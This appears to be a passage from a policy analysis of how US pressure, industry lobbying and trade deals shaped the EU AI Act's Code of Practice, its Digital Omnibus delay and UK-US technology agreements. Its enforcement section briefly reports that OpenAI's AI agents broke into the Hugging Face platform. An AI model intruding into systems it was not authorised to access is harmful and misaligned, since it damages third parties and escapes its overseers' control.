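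By the summer some critics believed that the process favoured American companies. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) claimed that the Commission had given a few of these companies private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official, so he may have had inside knowledge, but the article does not name its sources. Nemitz and Oueslati also argued that the Commission had put too much weight on winning signatures from large companies, which could then threaten not to sign. That gave companies influence over the text regardless of what Trump did.

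Some European companies also wanted a delay. On 30 June, 33 start-up founders and investors complained that the Code was incomplete and that companies could not comply with unfinished rules. On 3 July, 46 chief executives asked for a two-year pause in both the GPAI duties and the rules for high-risk systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Rules for General-Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*. The signatories included the heads of Airbus, ASML and Mistral, the French model developer.

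European industry's request resembled the one Bloomberg's source attributed to Washington, so if the Commission had agreed to it, pressure from European industry alone could have explained the decision. The Commission refused, and King & Spalding's *No 'Stop the Clock' for the EU AI Act* (2025) reports that it ruled out any pause or grace period. In November it proposed postponing the high-risk rules, but the GPAI duties had taken effect three months earlier.

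### What changed between March and July

The drafters reduced the safety chapter from 16 commitments to 10, mostly by merging them. The table shows substantive changes and three industry requests that the drafters refused wholly or in part.

| Subject | March draft | Final text | Who had asked for what |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risks to assess | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation; others optional | The same four, plus a structured search for others | Lawmakers wanted a wider range; industry wanted manipulation removed |
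| Assessment during development | Separate assessment for each model, due four weeks after notification | Merged into the company's general framework | Industry wanted this |
| Outside evaluation before release | Required unless the model is sufficiently safe | Required, with limited exceptions | Industry wanted it to be voluntary |
| Near misses | Developers track and report them | Reported only in connection with serious incidents | Industry wanted the duty removed |
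| Whistleblowers | Separate commitment not to retaliate | One example of good practice | Industry wanted a shorter, simpler Code |
| Training data collected by others | Developers check its copyright status | No such measure | Industry bodies objected to the copyright section |
| Publication | Information on systemic risks, where necessary | Summaries of frameworks and reports, where necessary | Lawmakers opposed late cuts |

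Under the final text, companies must look for risks to fundamental rights, privacy and democratic processes, which partly addresses the lawmakers' complaint. But each company decides for itself which of these risks count as systemic for its model. In the March draft, companies committed to using their assessments to "inform" the decision to release a model, whereas the final text allows them to release it only if they find the risks acceptable.

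The rules on protecting models against theft also changed. The March draft required at least the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. The final text lets each company set its own goal, as long as it covers insiders and outside attackers roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with up to €1 million and several months. The wording seems to have changed more than the level of protection required.

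The Code still requires outside evaluation, the requirement that companies had opposed most strongly. A company may skip it only in limited cases, for example when its model is no riskier than one already treated as safe, and must then justify the omission in its report to the AI Office.

The safety chapter also requires companies to give independent evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The industry response had proposed making this access more flexible, with bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) as one alternative.

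The final text is weaker on copyright. The European Commission's March draft had a measure on protected material that a developer obtained from a third party, such as a data set from another company, and the final chapter has no equivalent. It still includes measures for developers to respect robots.txt, the file that sets out which automated collection a website permits, and to avoid sites that courts or public authorities have identified as persistent infringers. The final text therefore still leaves a gap around the pirate sites that worried the Swedish rights holders. Industry lobbying is the most likely reason the measure was deleted, since technology trade bodies had singled out copyright in their response to the March draft.

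Requirements to disclose information to the regulator were weakened less than requirements to disclose it to the public. Developers still have to complete a standard form describing their models, which the industry response had proposed shortening, and give the AI Office largely unredacted safety reports. The public gets summaries without sensitive commercial details, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

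Comparing the March and July texts cannot show every concession. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that five members of the European Parliament, including Benifei and the conservative Axel Voss, accused the Commission of allowing last-minute cuts to public transparency and weaker provisions on risk. They also complained that most developers had reportedly seen the full final draft while the Parliament had not been consulted. If they were right, someone removed provisions from a later, unpublished draft, at the stage when pressure from Washington would have been hardest to see.

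The known changes to the Code fit industry lobbying better than deference to the United States. Companies had already asked for several of them in writing, and the Commission refused the delay that Washington reportedly wanted. American pressure may have made the Commission more willing to listen to the companies, but no published account links the letter to any particular edit.

### Who signed

By 30 July Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had said they would sign the Code, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. The Commission then published a list of signatories that also included Amazon, Cohere and IBM. Google wrote in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final version came closer to supporting innovation than earlier ones, but Google still feared that the Act and the Code would slow the development and use of AI in Europe.

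Meta refused to sign, and Kaplan said on 18 July that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The company had already said in February that it would not sign the version then under discussion. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, calling the copyright provisions overreach and other parts harmful to innovation. xAI must therefore show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties, and Meta must do so for all of its duties.

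Nemitz and Oueslati had argued that American companies were threatening not to sign the Code to show support for their government. Most of the large ones signed despite Washington's objections. They may have obtained enough changes, or preferred a known set of rules to arguing individually with the regulator. Their signatures made it harder for the US government to claim that American developers could not work with the Code.

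From 2 August every new GPAI model on the EU market had to comply with the Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Commission could not enforce the rules for another year, but that delay was already in the 2024 timetable and was not a concession to Washington.

### The trade deal and Trump's new threat

While companies were deciding whether to sign, the Commission was negotiating over tariffs. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Trump reached a political agreement on 27 July. Its main terms, according to Thompson Hine's *Details Emerge on the U.S.-EU Trade Deal Announced in July* (2025), were that the EU would abolish tariffs on American industrial goods and the United States would charge 15% on most European goods. American duties on steel and aluminium stayed at 50%.

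The two sides published the details on 21 August in the *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework on an agreement* (European Commission, 2025), which the German Marshall Fund (2025) describes as not legally binding. They committed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU confirmed that it would not adopt network usage fees, which would make large online services pay telecoms companies for the traffic they generate. Both sides also agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions.

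The fees were among the foreign measures that Trump had threatened in February to answer with tariffs, so this concession matched an American demand. But the EU had no such fees in force, so it gave up a possible future rule while keeping its existing ones.

The joint statement does not mention the AI Act, the Digital Services Act or the Digital Markets Act, although it names several other EU laws that Washington disliked. The EU promised American companies flexibility under its carbon border charge and agreed to propose changes to its law on companies' responsibility for human rights and environmental harm in their supply chains. European negotiators were therefore willing to put specific laws into a trade deal, but they kept the main digital laws out. The Commission maintained that those laws had not been up for negotiation.

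The phrase "unjustified digital trade barriers" allowed the dispute to continue, because neither side had to accept the other's view of which barriers were unjustified. On 25 August Trump threatened "substantial" additional tariffs on countries that kept digital taxes, or rules on digital services and markets, that he considered discriminatory. The next day the Commission answered that the EU and its member states had a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on their territory.

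Trump did not mention the AI Act, but his threat included restrictions on exports of American chips. Four days earlier the EU had said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres.

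## September 2025 to October 2026: the Technology Prosperity Deal and British regulation

Trump and Starmer signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a memorandum on AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology, during Trump's state visit to Britain in September 2025. Just over three weeks earlier, Trump had threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he disliked, and Britain was one of them. Critics feared that Britain would give up its power to regulate American companies in return for the deal. The text did not require this, but within three months the United States had suspended the deal, complaining about Britain's digital services tax, online safety rules and food standards.

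### What the two governments signed

Most of the AI part of the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, signed at Chequers on 18 September, concerns joint research. British and American science agencies intend to share computing power and develop models for medicine, fusion energy and space exploration. Three clauses matter more for regulation:

- The governments intend to work on "advancing pro-innovation AI policy frameworks" and to encourage the use of British and American AI.
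- They intend to promote exports of the "full stack of chips, data centers, and models", meaning everything a customer needs to run AI.
- They intend to bring AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, closer together through shared methods of measuring models, research on the most advanced capabilities and exchanges of staff.

The memorandum does not define "pro-innovation". In the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025), Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the United States was "advancing pro-innovation policies worldwide", which suggests he saw the deal as a way to spread American policy abroad. British ministers could read the term as a description of their existing approach, since the preamble describes both countries' regulation as pro-innovation. Labour had also presented its AI bill as a narrow measure that would leave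 most companies alone, so ministers could have called the bill pro-innovation too.

In *US, UK tech deal reveals regulation, policy, safety ventures*, Hersey (2025) traced the export clause's phrase "full stack" to the AI Action Plan that Trump's advisers published in July 2025. The clause also covers British exports, but American companies dominate the market for the three products it covers.

The clause on the two institutes supported work that AISI was already doing, although by then CAISI also had a duty to resist foreign regulation.

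The AI part of the Technology Prosperity Deal sets no targets and names no law that either country should change. The nuclear part sets targets of two years for reviewing a reactor design and one year for licensing a site. The memorandum uses the word "safety" once, in the nuclear part.

The memorandum creates no legally binding obligations and commits neither government to spend money. Cooperation has to take place within national law, so a British Act on frontier AI would not breach the memorandum. Either government may withdraw, with 180 days' notice if the two cannot agree on a date.

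The United States did not need to use that procedure, because another clause ties the technology deal to trade. The memorandum "becomes operative alongside substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, the tariff agreement that the two countries reached in May 2025. The text does not define "substantive progress" or specify who decides whether it has been made. American officials dissatisfied with the trade talks could therefore hold up cooperation on AI over a trade dispute, such as one about beef.

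### The £31 billion of company pledges

On 16 September, two days before the signing, the British government announced that American companies had committed a combined £31 billion to AI infrastructure and related technology in Britain. According to TechInformed, the companies included Microsoft, Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. Press reports often treated these commitments as part of the memorandum. For example, Smout (2025), in *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain*, described the agreement as a $40 billion deal, although no company had signed it.

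Microsoft accounted for £22 billion of the total and Google for £5 billion, according to Capacity's *US ices out the UK*. Microsoft's figure covered the years to 2028, and roughly half of it was for running its British operations. Google's covered two years and included research and engineering. Google opened a data centre at Waltham Cross in Hertfordshire on the day of the announcement, but it had announced that project in January 2024, before Labour took office.

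Other figures were vaguer. The government said a new AI "growth zone" in north-east England, an area with faster planning and power connections for data centres, could attract up to £30 billion and create 5,000 jobs. OpenAI had said it would explore using up to 8,000 advanced chips in Britain in early 2026, and perhaps 31,000 later, in a project called Stargate UK.

OpenAI paused Stargate UK in April 2026, two months after the British and American governments had resumed talks, so better relations between them did not save the project. By October, *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) described pledges linked to the deal as abandoned and noted public opposition to the data centres the deal depended on. Outsiders cannot easily check how much of the remaining pledged money companies have spent, because the totals cover several years and mix new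 buildings with ordinary running costs.

The pledges were also independent of the memorandum. Microsoft could reduce its spending without consulting the White House, and its plans did not depend on whether the White House suspended the memorandum.

### The digital services tax and the suspension

Britain's digital services tax takes 2% of the revenue that search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. It applies only to groups that earn more than £500 million worldwide from these services, with more than £25 million of it from British users. The tax raised £808 million in the 2024–25 financial year, according to the Common Dreams article *Despite 'Big Tariff' Threat From Trump, UK Urged to 'Raise, Not Abolish'*.

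British officials had considered softening the tax while negotiating the Economic Prosperity Deal in spring 2025. Sylhet Mirror's *US puts £31bn tech ‘prosperity deal’ with Britain on ice* describes a proposal to spread it across more companies, which would have cut American firms' bills without reducing the total raised. Officials also promised to review how Britain enforced its online safety rules. MS NOW's *U.K. prime minister says online content moderation could be part of trade* reports that Starmer acknowledged in Parliament that such a review was under discussion.

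The May agreement left the tax unchanged. Americans for Tax Reform, which campaigns against taxes, complained in *US-UK Trade Deal Disappoints* that the agreement also did nothing about Britain's competition law for large digital companies. The Centre for European Reform (2025), a think tank, came to nearly the opposite conclusion that July. It thought London appeared to have made concessions on many of Trump's technology demands, citing Britain's well-publicised decisions not to follow EU approaches. Both accounts can be accurate, because Americans for Tax Reform was looking at laws already in force, while the think tank was looking at rules that Britain had chosen not to make.

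The government's November 2025 Budget again left the digital tax unchanged. A ministerial statement on 1 December, *UK-US Trade* (UK Parliament, 2025), reported that talks were continuing on digital matters, among other subjects, and described those on pharmaceuticals and heavy trucks as constructive. But City AM's *US puts UK tech deal on ice after Budget digital tax move* reported that American officials were increasingly irritated by the tax and by British food rules that kept out some American farm products.

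The New York Times reported in mid-December that the United States had paused the technology deal, and British officials confirmed it on 16 December. American officials cited online safety rules as a third grievance, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain* (2025). British ministers insisted that they would not negotiate away digital regulation or taxes. Fattahi (2025), in *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal*, argued that the suspension exposed the weakness of trying to attract American investment while keeping regulatory autonomy.

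As a sanction, the suspension did fairly little harm to either government. It delayed research programmes and meetings but left in place the lower tariffs on British cars and steel that Starmer had won in May.

Talks on the technology deal restarted in February 2026, according to a Financial Times report that Kirkwood cites, but talks on the tax and online safety rules remained stalled. In April, with relations already poor because Starmer had refused to join the war against Iran, Trump told reporters that he would "probably put a big tariff on the UK" if it kept the tax. Quinn, in *They're trying to make a quick buck*, also quotes him as saying that the tariff would bring in at least as much as Britain was collecting from the tax. Downing Street replied that its position on the tax was unchanged.

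In late June, Trump raised the threat to a 100% tariff on any country that taxed American technology companies in this way (Ingham, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that tax US tech giants*). At that rate, a tariff on just £808 million of British goods would raise as much as the digital tax had raised in a year.

Burnham's government sounded more flexible than Starmer's. The Trump administration warned that the 100% tariff was "not a bluff", and by 19 August Britain had indicated that it was willing to reconsider its digital services tax, according to *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (Ventura, 2026). Kirkwood, citing Politico, reports more narrowly that Britain would discuss the tax but replace it only when a global system was ready. Britain had already promised to replace it on those terms in the truce of October 2021,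 so on this account Burnham conceded little more than a willingness to talk.

The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, also objected more broadly that Britain's alignment with EU rules was making it harder to expand the 2025 trade agreement, according to Euronews' *Trump trade envoy claims London is choosing 'Brussels over America'* (2026). Britain still agreed with the EU in November to launch a digital partnership the following year, and techUK's *What does the EU-UK Summit Joint Statement mean for tech?* lists AI security and safety among the subjects it could cover.

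Ministers faced pressure at home to keep the tax. On 21 September, the day before Burnham met Trump in New York, civil society groups wrote to Burnham asking him to defend it and extend it to AI companies (Tax Justice UK, *Don’t cave in to Trump on digital services tax*, 2026). The tax was still in force in late October, after six months of explicit threats. Canada, by contrast, had abandoned its own digital tax two days after Trump broke off trade talks.

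### Whether the deal held back AI rules

No clause in the deal forbids a frontier AI law, so it could have restrained Britain only by changing what ministers expected. Lawyers quoted in Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption* thought it could shape how British law and regulation developed. The governments planned to review progress every year, and a company that disliked a British proposal could ask at each review whether it was still "pro-innovation". *The US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal*, by the transatlantic business group BritishAmerican Business, divided the memorandum into 27 numbered commitments and assessed them. Lobbyists can use such a list to hold ministers to loosely worded commitments, even if no court would enforce them.

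It is hard to blame the memorandum for the missing bill, because ministers had already postponed the bill in February and June 2025, months before they signed. The memorandum was then on hold from December to February. Ministers also worked on compulsory testing during Starmer's last months in office, after the technology talks had resumed, so they evidently did not think the "pro-innovation" clause ruled it out.

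Washington's known complaints during the dispute concerned other rules.

| British rule | What Washington wanted | What Britain offered | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digital services tax | Repeal | Considered a softer version in 2025; agreed to discuss the tax in 2026 | Still 2% in October 2026 |
| Online safety rules | Lighter treatment of American platforms | A review of enforcement | Law in force; talks stalled |
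| Food standards | Entry for restricted farm products | Lower tariffs on some products, including beef | Ministers stood by the standards in December 2025 |
| Frontier AI bill | No known public demand | Nothing | Government had not introduced it |

Britain kept its tax despite a threat of 100% tariffs, which is some evidence that it did not drop the AI bill out of deference, especially as Washington had not mentioned the bill. That evidence is limited because repealing the tax would have been politically harder than delaying the bill. Repeal would have lost £808 million a year, required a public announcement and angered the groups that wrote to Burnham, whereas ministers could delay the bill simply by continuing to promise a consultation. The Centre for European Reform's observation about rules Britain chose not to make therefore remains relevant.

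The memorandum may still have made the bill slightly less attractive by giving ministers one more arrangement with Washington to lose. No minister or official has described the memorandum as a reason for delaying the bill.

### The argument over a digital trade agreement

A binding agreement could restrict Britain more. Britain and the United States are negotiating a digital trade agreement, which the Trade Justice Movement, a British coalition of campaign groups, examines in its October 2026 report *The Price of the Deal*. Recent American trade agreements protect source code and algorithms. The Trade Justice Movement's main warning about AI is that such clauses make it much harder for regulators to require safety tests, independent audits or information about how systems work, according to *New analysis shows the UK-US Digital Trade Agreement puts Big Tech regulation*, a summary by the Australian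 campaign network AFTINET.

Under a typical clause in the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada that took effect in 2020, a government may not demand access to a foreign company's source code, or to an algorithm written in it, as a condition of letting the company sell its software. Regulators and courts may still demand access for a specific investigation or inspection. *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (2025), an academic policy brief, argues that such clauses make AI harder to audit. It recommends removing them or rewriting them to protect trade secrets without preventing oversight.

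How much such a clause would obstruct a British frontier law depends on what the law required. A duty to hand over source code before every release would probably conflict with the clause. But AISI can learn a great deal without source code by giving a finished model questions and tasks. It is less clear whether the clause would protect a model's weights, the numbers set during training, which regulators might need for a deeper examination.

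Project DISCO, a website run by an American technology trade association, makes the industry case for a digital trade agreement. It argues that companies need legal certainty before they invest in AI, and that Britain should first end its digital services tax. It also says Britain should base fines on a company's British turnover. For a company with £100 billion in worldwide sales and £3 billion in Britain, that would cut a maximum fine of 10% from £10 billion to £300 million. A fine that size might not deter a developer that earns most of its money elsewhere.

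The certainty argument is reasonable, since a company planning a data centre to last 20 years has reason to care about future rules. But American companies promised £31 billion while the tax and the Online Safety Act were in force, which suggests neither was a decisive obstacle to investment. Project DISCO also proposes a "do-no-harm approach", under which governments would consider possible harm to innovation before putting forward digital regulation. British ministers already do this, but writing the principle into a trade agreement would let Washington complain about an AI bill before Parliament had seen it.

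US senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, complains that AI companies are turning disputed regulatory questions into trade concessions that escape public scrutiny (Stanciuc 2026, *Warren accuses AI firms of using trade deals to escape oversight*). Her criticism fits Project DISCO's proposals better than it fits the memorandum, which contains no such concessions. The digital trade agreement is still unfinished, so the Trade Justice Movement had to infer its likely contents from other American deals. Britain might obtain an exception for safety testing, as long as its negotiators ask for one before ministers decide what British law should require.

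## November 2025 to August 2026: the EU delays part of the AI Act

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone part of the AI Act. The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It gave companies 12 to 16 more months to meet the rules for high-risk systems, such as software used in hiring or policing. The duties for general-purpose AI models, which include frontier models, kept every date set in 2024. American officials pressed the EU to loosen its digital rules during these months, but their public complaints were mostly about laws other than the AI Act. Missing technical standards and pressure from European companies and governments explain most of the delay.

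### From the leaked draft to the final law

On 7 November 2025 the Financial Times published details of a leaked draft, in an article that The Irish Times reprinted as *EU set to water down landmark AI Act after pressure from big tech* (2025). The Commission was considering a one-year grace period for companies that broke the high-risk rules, most of which were due to start in August 2026, and an extra year for generative AI systems already on the market. Under the draft, fines for breaking the Act's transparency rules, which require chatbots to identify themselves and companies to label deepfakes, would not start until August 2027. Nolan (2025) reported in *EU considers weakening landmark AI Act amid pressure from Trump* that a Commission spokesman said officials had made no formal decision.

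The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) followed 12 days later. The Commission had replaced the one-year grace period with a start date that depended on technical standards. European standards bodies write these at the Commission's request, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. The high-risk rules would begin six or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that the standards and other support were ready. Without that confirmation, they would begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The Commission had also dropped the general delay to transparency fines.

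The Parliament and the member states had to agree on the delay before 2 August 2026, when the high-risk rules would otherwise start. On 26 March MEPs approved their amendments by 569 votes to 45, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Negotiators hoped to finish in late April but disagreed about the list of regulated products, as Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. They reached a deal on 7 May. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, published by a German body that represents workplace safety in standard-setting, describes a late and contentious amendment that left requirements for AI in machinery to the EU's separate machinery law. The known dispute was therefore about machinery, which matters more to European manufacturers than to OpenAI or Google.

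MEPs adopted the agreed text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament. The member states approved it on 29 June, and the EU published it on 24 July. The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), removes the link between the rules' start dates and the readiness of standards, and sets the start dates at the latest dates the Commission had proposed. This gives companies certainty, but the rules can no longer start early if the standards are ready sooner.

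The lawmakers also changed the substance of the Act:

- Fewer products count as high-risk, because AI that only assists users or improves performance is no longer a "safety component" unless its failure would endanger health or safety.
- Companies must support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it.
- Companies slightly too big to count as small or medium-sized get simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines.
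- From 2 December 2026 the Act bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Developers of general systems can avoid the ban by building in adequate safeguards.

The new ban was not in the Commission's proposal. It is a stricter rule, and it applies to American developers as well as to the makers of "nudification" apps.

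### Which dates moved

| Rule | Date in the 2024 Act | Date after the Omnibus | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk systems for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months later |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months later |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Four months later |
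| The same marks, for newer systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | None |
| National test schemes ("sandboxes") for AI products | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | 12 months later |
| **GPAI duties, for models released from August 2025** | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | None |
| **Commission's power to enforce GPAI duties and impose fines** | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | None |
| **GPAI duties, for models released before August 2025** | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 | None |

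The postponement of the high-risk rules will still have effects after 2027, because the Act exempts systems already on the market when those rules start until their makers significantly change the design. A company that first sells a recruitment tool in autumn 2027 can therefore keep selling the same version indefinitely without meeting the rules. Under the original timetable, the exemption would have covered only tools on the market before August 2026. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

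The text of the Omnibus does not support the common description of it as a delay to the EU's rules for frontier models. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the amended articles, gives the original dates for the GPAI duties. During the negotiations, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out that delaying the high-risk rules did not directly affect the Commission's powers over GPAI developers.

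The wording of the leaked draft probably contributed to the confusion. It offered extra time to providers of "generative AI systems", which sounds like the companies that build the largest models, although the Act treats a system, such as a chatbot, separately from the model it runs on. The draft justified the extra time in almost the same words that the final law uses for machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Frontier developers gained four months to add those marks to existing products, but no extra time to test their models for dangerous capabilities, report serious incidents or protect the models against theft.

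The lawmakers made one change to the chapter on GPAI models, removing the Commission's power to formally approve a code of practice and give it general validity across the EU. The Commission now only has to assess whether a code is adequate and publish the result. The lawmakers reasoned that formal approval was unnecessary because codes have limited legal effect. The change has little practical effect, since companies can still rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate.

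The Omnibus also strengthened the AI Office, which now has sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems that a company builds on its own model or one from its corporate group. It supervises OpenAI's own chatbot, for example, while national authorities supervise a chatbot that a bank has built on OpenAI's model. The AI Office can inspect business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. To enforce its decisions, it can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover, which is about €14 million for a company with annual sales of €100 billion. The change gives Brussels more power over American companies, though they may prefer one regulator to 27.

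### American pressure

The best evidence of American influence on the Omnibus is a senior EU official's remark to the Financial Times that Brussels had been "engaging" with Washington about possible changes to its digital laws, including the AI Act. In August 2025 the Commission had maintained that its main digital laws were not up for negotiation in the trade deal, but the remark suggests that it was discussing changes to them with Washington by the autumn. "Engaging" could mean anything from keeping American officials informed to accepting their requests, and the official did not say which provisions the two sides had discussed.

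The Irish Times also reported that officials had feared Trump might start a trade war or cut off intelligence or weapons for Ukraine, that this fear had contributed to the trade deal, and that they remained wary of provoking him. Delaying the rules out of such fear would be deference rather than a change of mind, but the article attributed the fear to officials in general and did not report that anyone had drafted the Omnibus because of it.

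American demands became more explicit after the Commission published its proposal. On 24 November Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, met EU trade ministers in Brussels and linked relief from the 50% American duties on steel and aluminium to a more "balanced" EU approach to digital rules. He also wanted the EU to settle its outstanding cases against American technology companies. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, called this blackmail.

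On 5 December the Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. On 16 December the US trade representative's office threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies if the EU did not change course, and named SAP, Siemens, Spotify, DHL and Mistral among possible targets. It also complained that the EU had failed to engage meaningfully with American concerns, which seems inconsistent with the official's account in November. On 23 December the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act and the AI Act.

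Lutnick's offer and the December threats came after the proposal, so they cannot have caused it. They could have influenced the later negotiations, but the changes to the text show little sign of this. The Parliament and the member states did not change the GPAI dates, and they added a ban that American developers must obey. In January 2026, weeks after the threats, the Commission opened a formal investigation into X over sexualised images made with Grok, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

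### European reasons for the delay

The lawmakers said they delayed the rules because the standards, other technical specifications and official guidance that companies needed to comply were behind schedule, and many governments had not set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. Member states had until August 2025 to notify the Commission of their contact points, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

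This explanation is credible because it fits which rules were delayed. A company selling a high-risk system needed standards to know, for example, how accurate the system had to be, and those standards did not exist. GPAI developers had been able to use the Code of Practice since July 2025, so the same argument did not apply to them. But the Commission was partly responsible for the shortage, since it wrote the guidance and supervised the standards work. It could also have postponed only the duties that depended on missing standards.

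Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, had made the economic case for lighter regulation before Trump won the 2024 election. In his September 2024 report on European competitiveness, which Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had requested, he argued that Europe was falling behind the United States largely because of weakness in technology, and that overlapping digital rules held back smaller companies in particular. In September 2025 he called for a pause in the high-risk stage of the AI Act until its drawbacks were clearer. That month the Commission began asking for ideas on simplifying its AI, data and cybersecurity rules. The resulting AI proposal was the seventh in a series of simplification packages that covered much more than technology.

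European companies wanted a broader delay than the Omnibus gave them. In July 2025, 46 chief executives asked for a two-year pause that would also have covered the GPAI duties. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had called for a pause in June 2025. On 18 November, the day before the Omnibus proposal, France and Germany backed a 12-month delay to the high-risk rules.

American companies also benefited from the delay, since they sell software for hiring, policing and other high-risk uses. Nolan notes that Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had criticised the Act's definition of "high-risk" as too broad. But if deference to Washington had shaped the Omnibus, the Commission would probably have eased the GPAI duties first, because the only confirmed American objection to a specific EU AI rule, in April 2025, concerned the Code that spells out those duties.

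American pressure probably made the Commission more willing to reopen the AI Act, and it may have made a delay easier to defend within the Commission. The high-risk rules would probably have been delayed even without that pressure, because two of the EU's largest governments and many of its leading companies wanted a delay, and the standards were not ready.

### Enforcement from August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained its powers over GPAI developers, on the date legislators had set two years earlier. Through the AI Office it can demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability in the EU or withdraw it from the market. It can also impose fines under the Act. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a panel of 60 independent experts will support the work and that Alessandro Abate, a computer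 scientist at Oxford, will be its lead scientific adviser. The Commission also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

The AI Office started cautiously. A Commission official said it wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. Critics wanted more urgency, because in July OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The MEP Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company blog post, as 高 reports. The Commission did not yet have the power to fine OpenAI in July.

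Staffing may limit what the AI Office can do. In a report cited by Lawfare, the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose AI by 2030. The Omnibus requires the EU to give the office adequate resources but leaves the amount to the normal budget process.

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests to GPAI developers in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. Mätzler's firm represents GPAI developers, so he may have seen the requests himself. According to Mondaq, they fell into two groups:

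- Some developers had to answer questions about the safety and security of their models, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.
- More than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary of their training data, and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office, had to provide a summary and explain how they complied with copyright law.

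Lawyers describe the legal force of these requests differently. Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled them "Simple request for information", and under the Omnibus a company may decline to answer a simple request about an AI system. Mondaq calls these requests legally binding, because the Commission can fine a GPAI developer as heavily for ignoring one as for breaching its other duties. Mondaq's reading seems better, because the power to question GPAI developers comes from a separate article of the Act.

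By 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Some of the companies were Chinese, so the inquiry did not single out American developers. The Commission had not named any of the companies, and receiving a request does not mean a company has broken the law.

Help Net Security had expected the new powers to worsen relations between the Commission and American developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But the published accounts of the requests mention no protest from the American government. It had less to object to than in earlier disputes, because the Commission had kept the recipients' names confidential and the requests placed little burden on the companies. The fine on Google in September 2025 drew a tariff threat the same day. A first fine under the GPAI rules would be a harder test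 of whether the Commission is willing to enforce them against American companies.

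## How dependence on American chips, cloud and models gives Washington leverage

Britain and the EU run most of their AI on chips designed in the United States, rent much of their computing power from American cloud companies and rely on American developers for the most capable models. The US government can restrict exports of all three, so it could respond to a European fine or a British AI law with export restrictions as well as tariffs. In 2026 it restricted exports of models, mainly because it feared cyberattacks, and British and European users lost access along with everyone else abroad. No published account shows Washington offering to restore access in return for a change in British or EU law.

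### Chips and the export rule of January 2025

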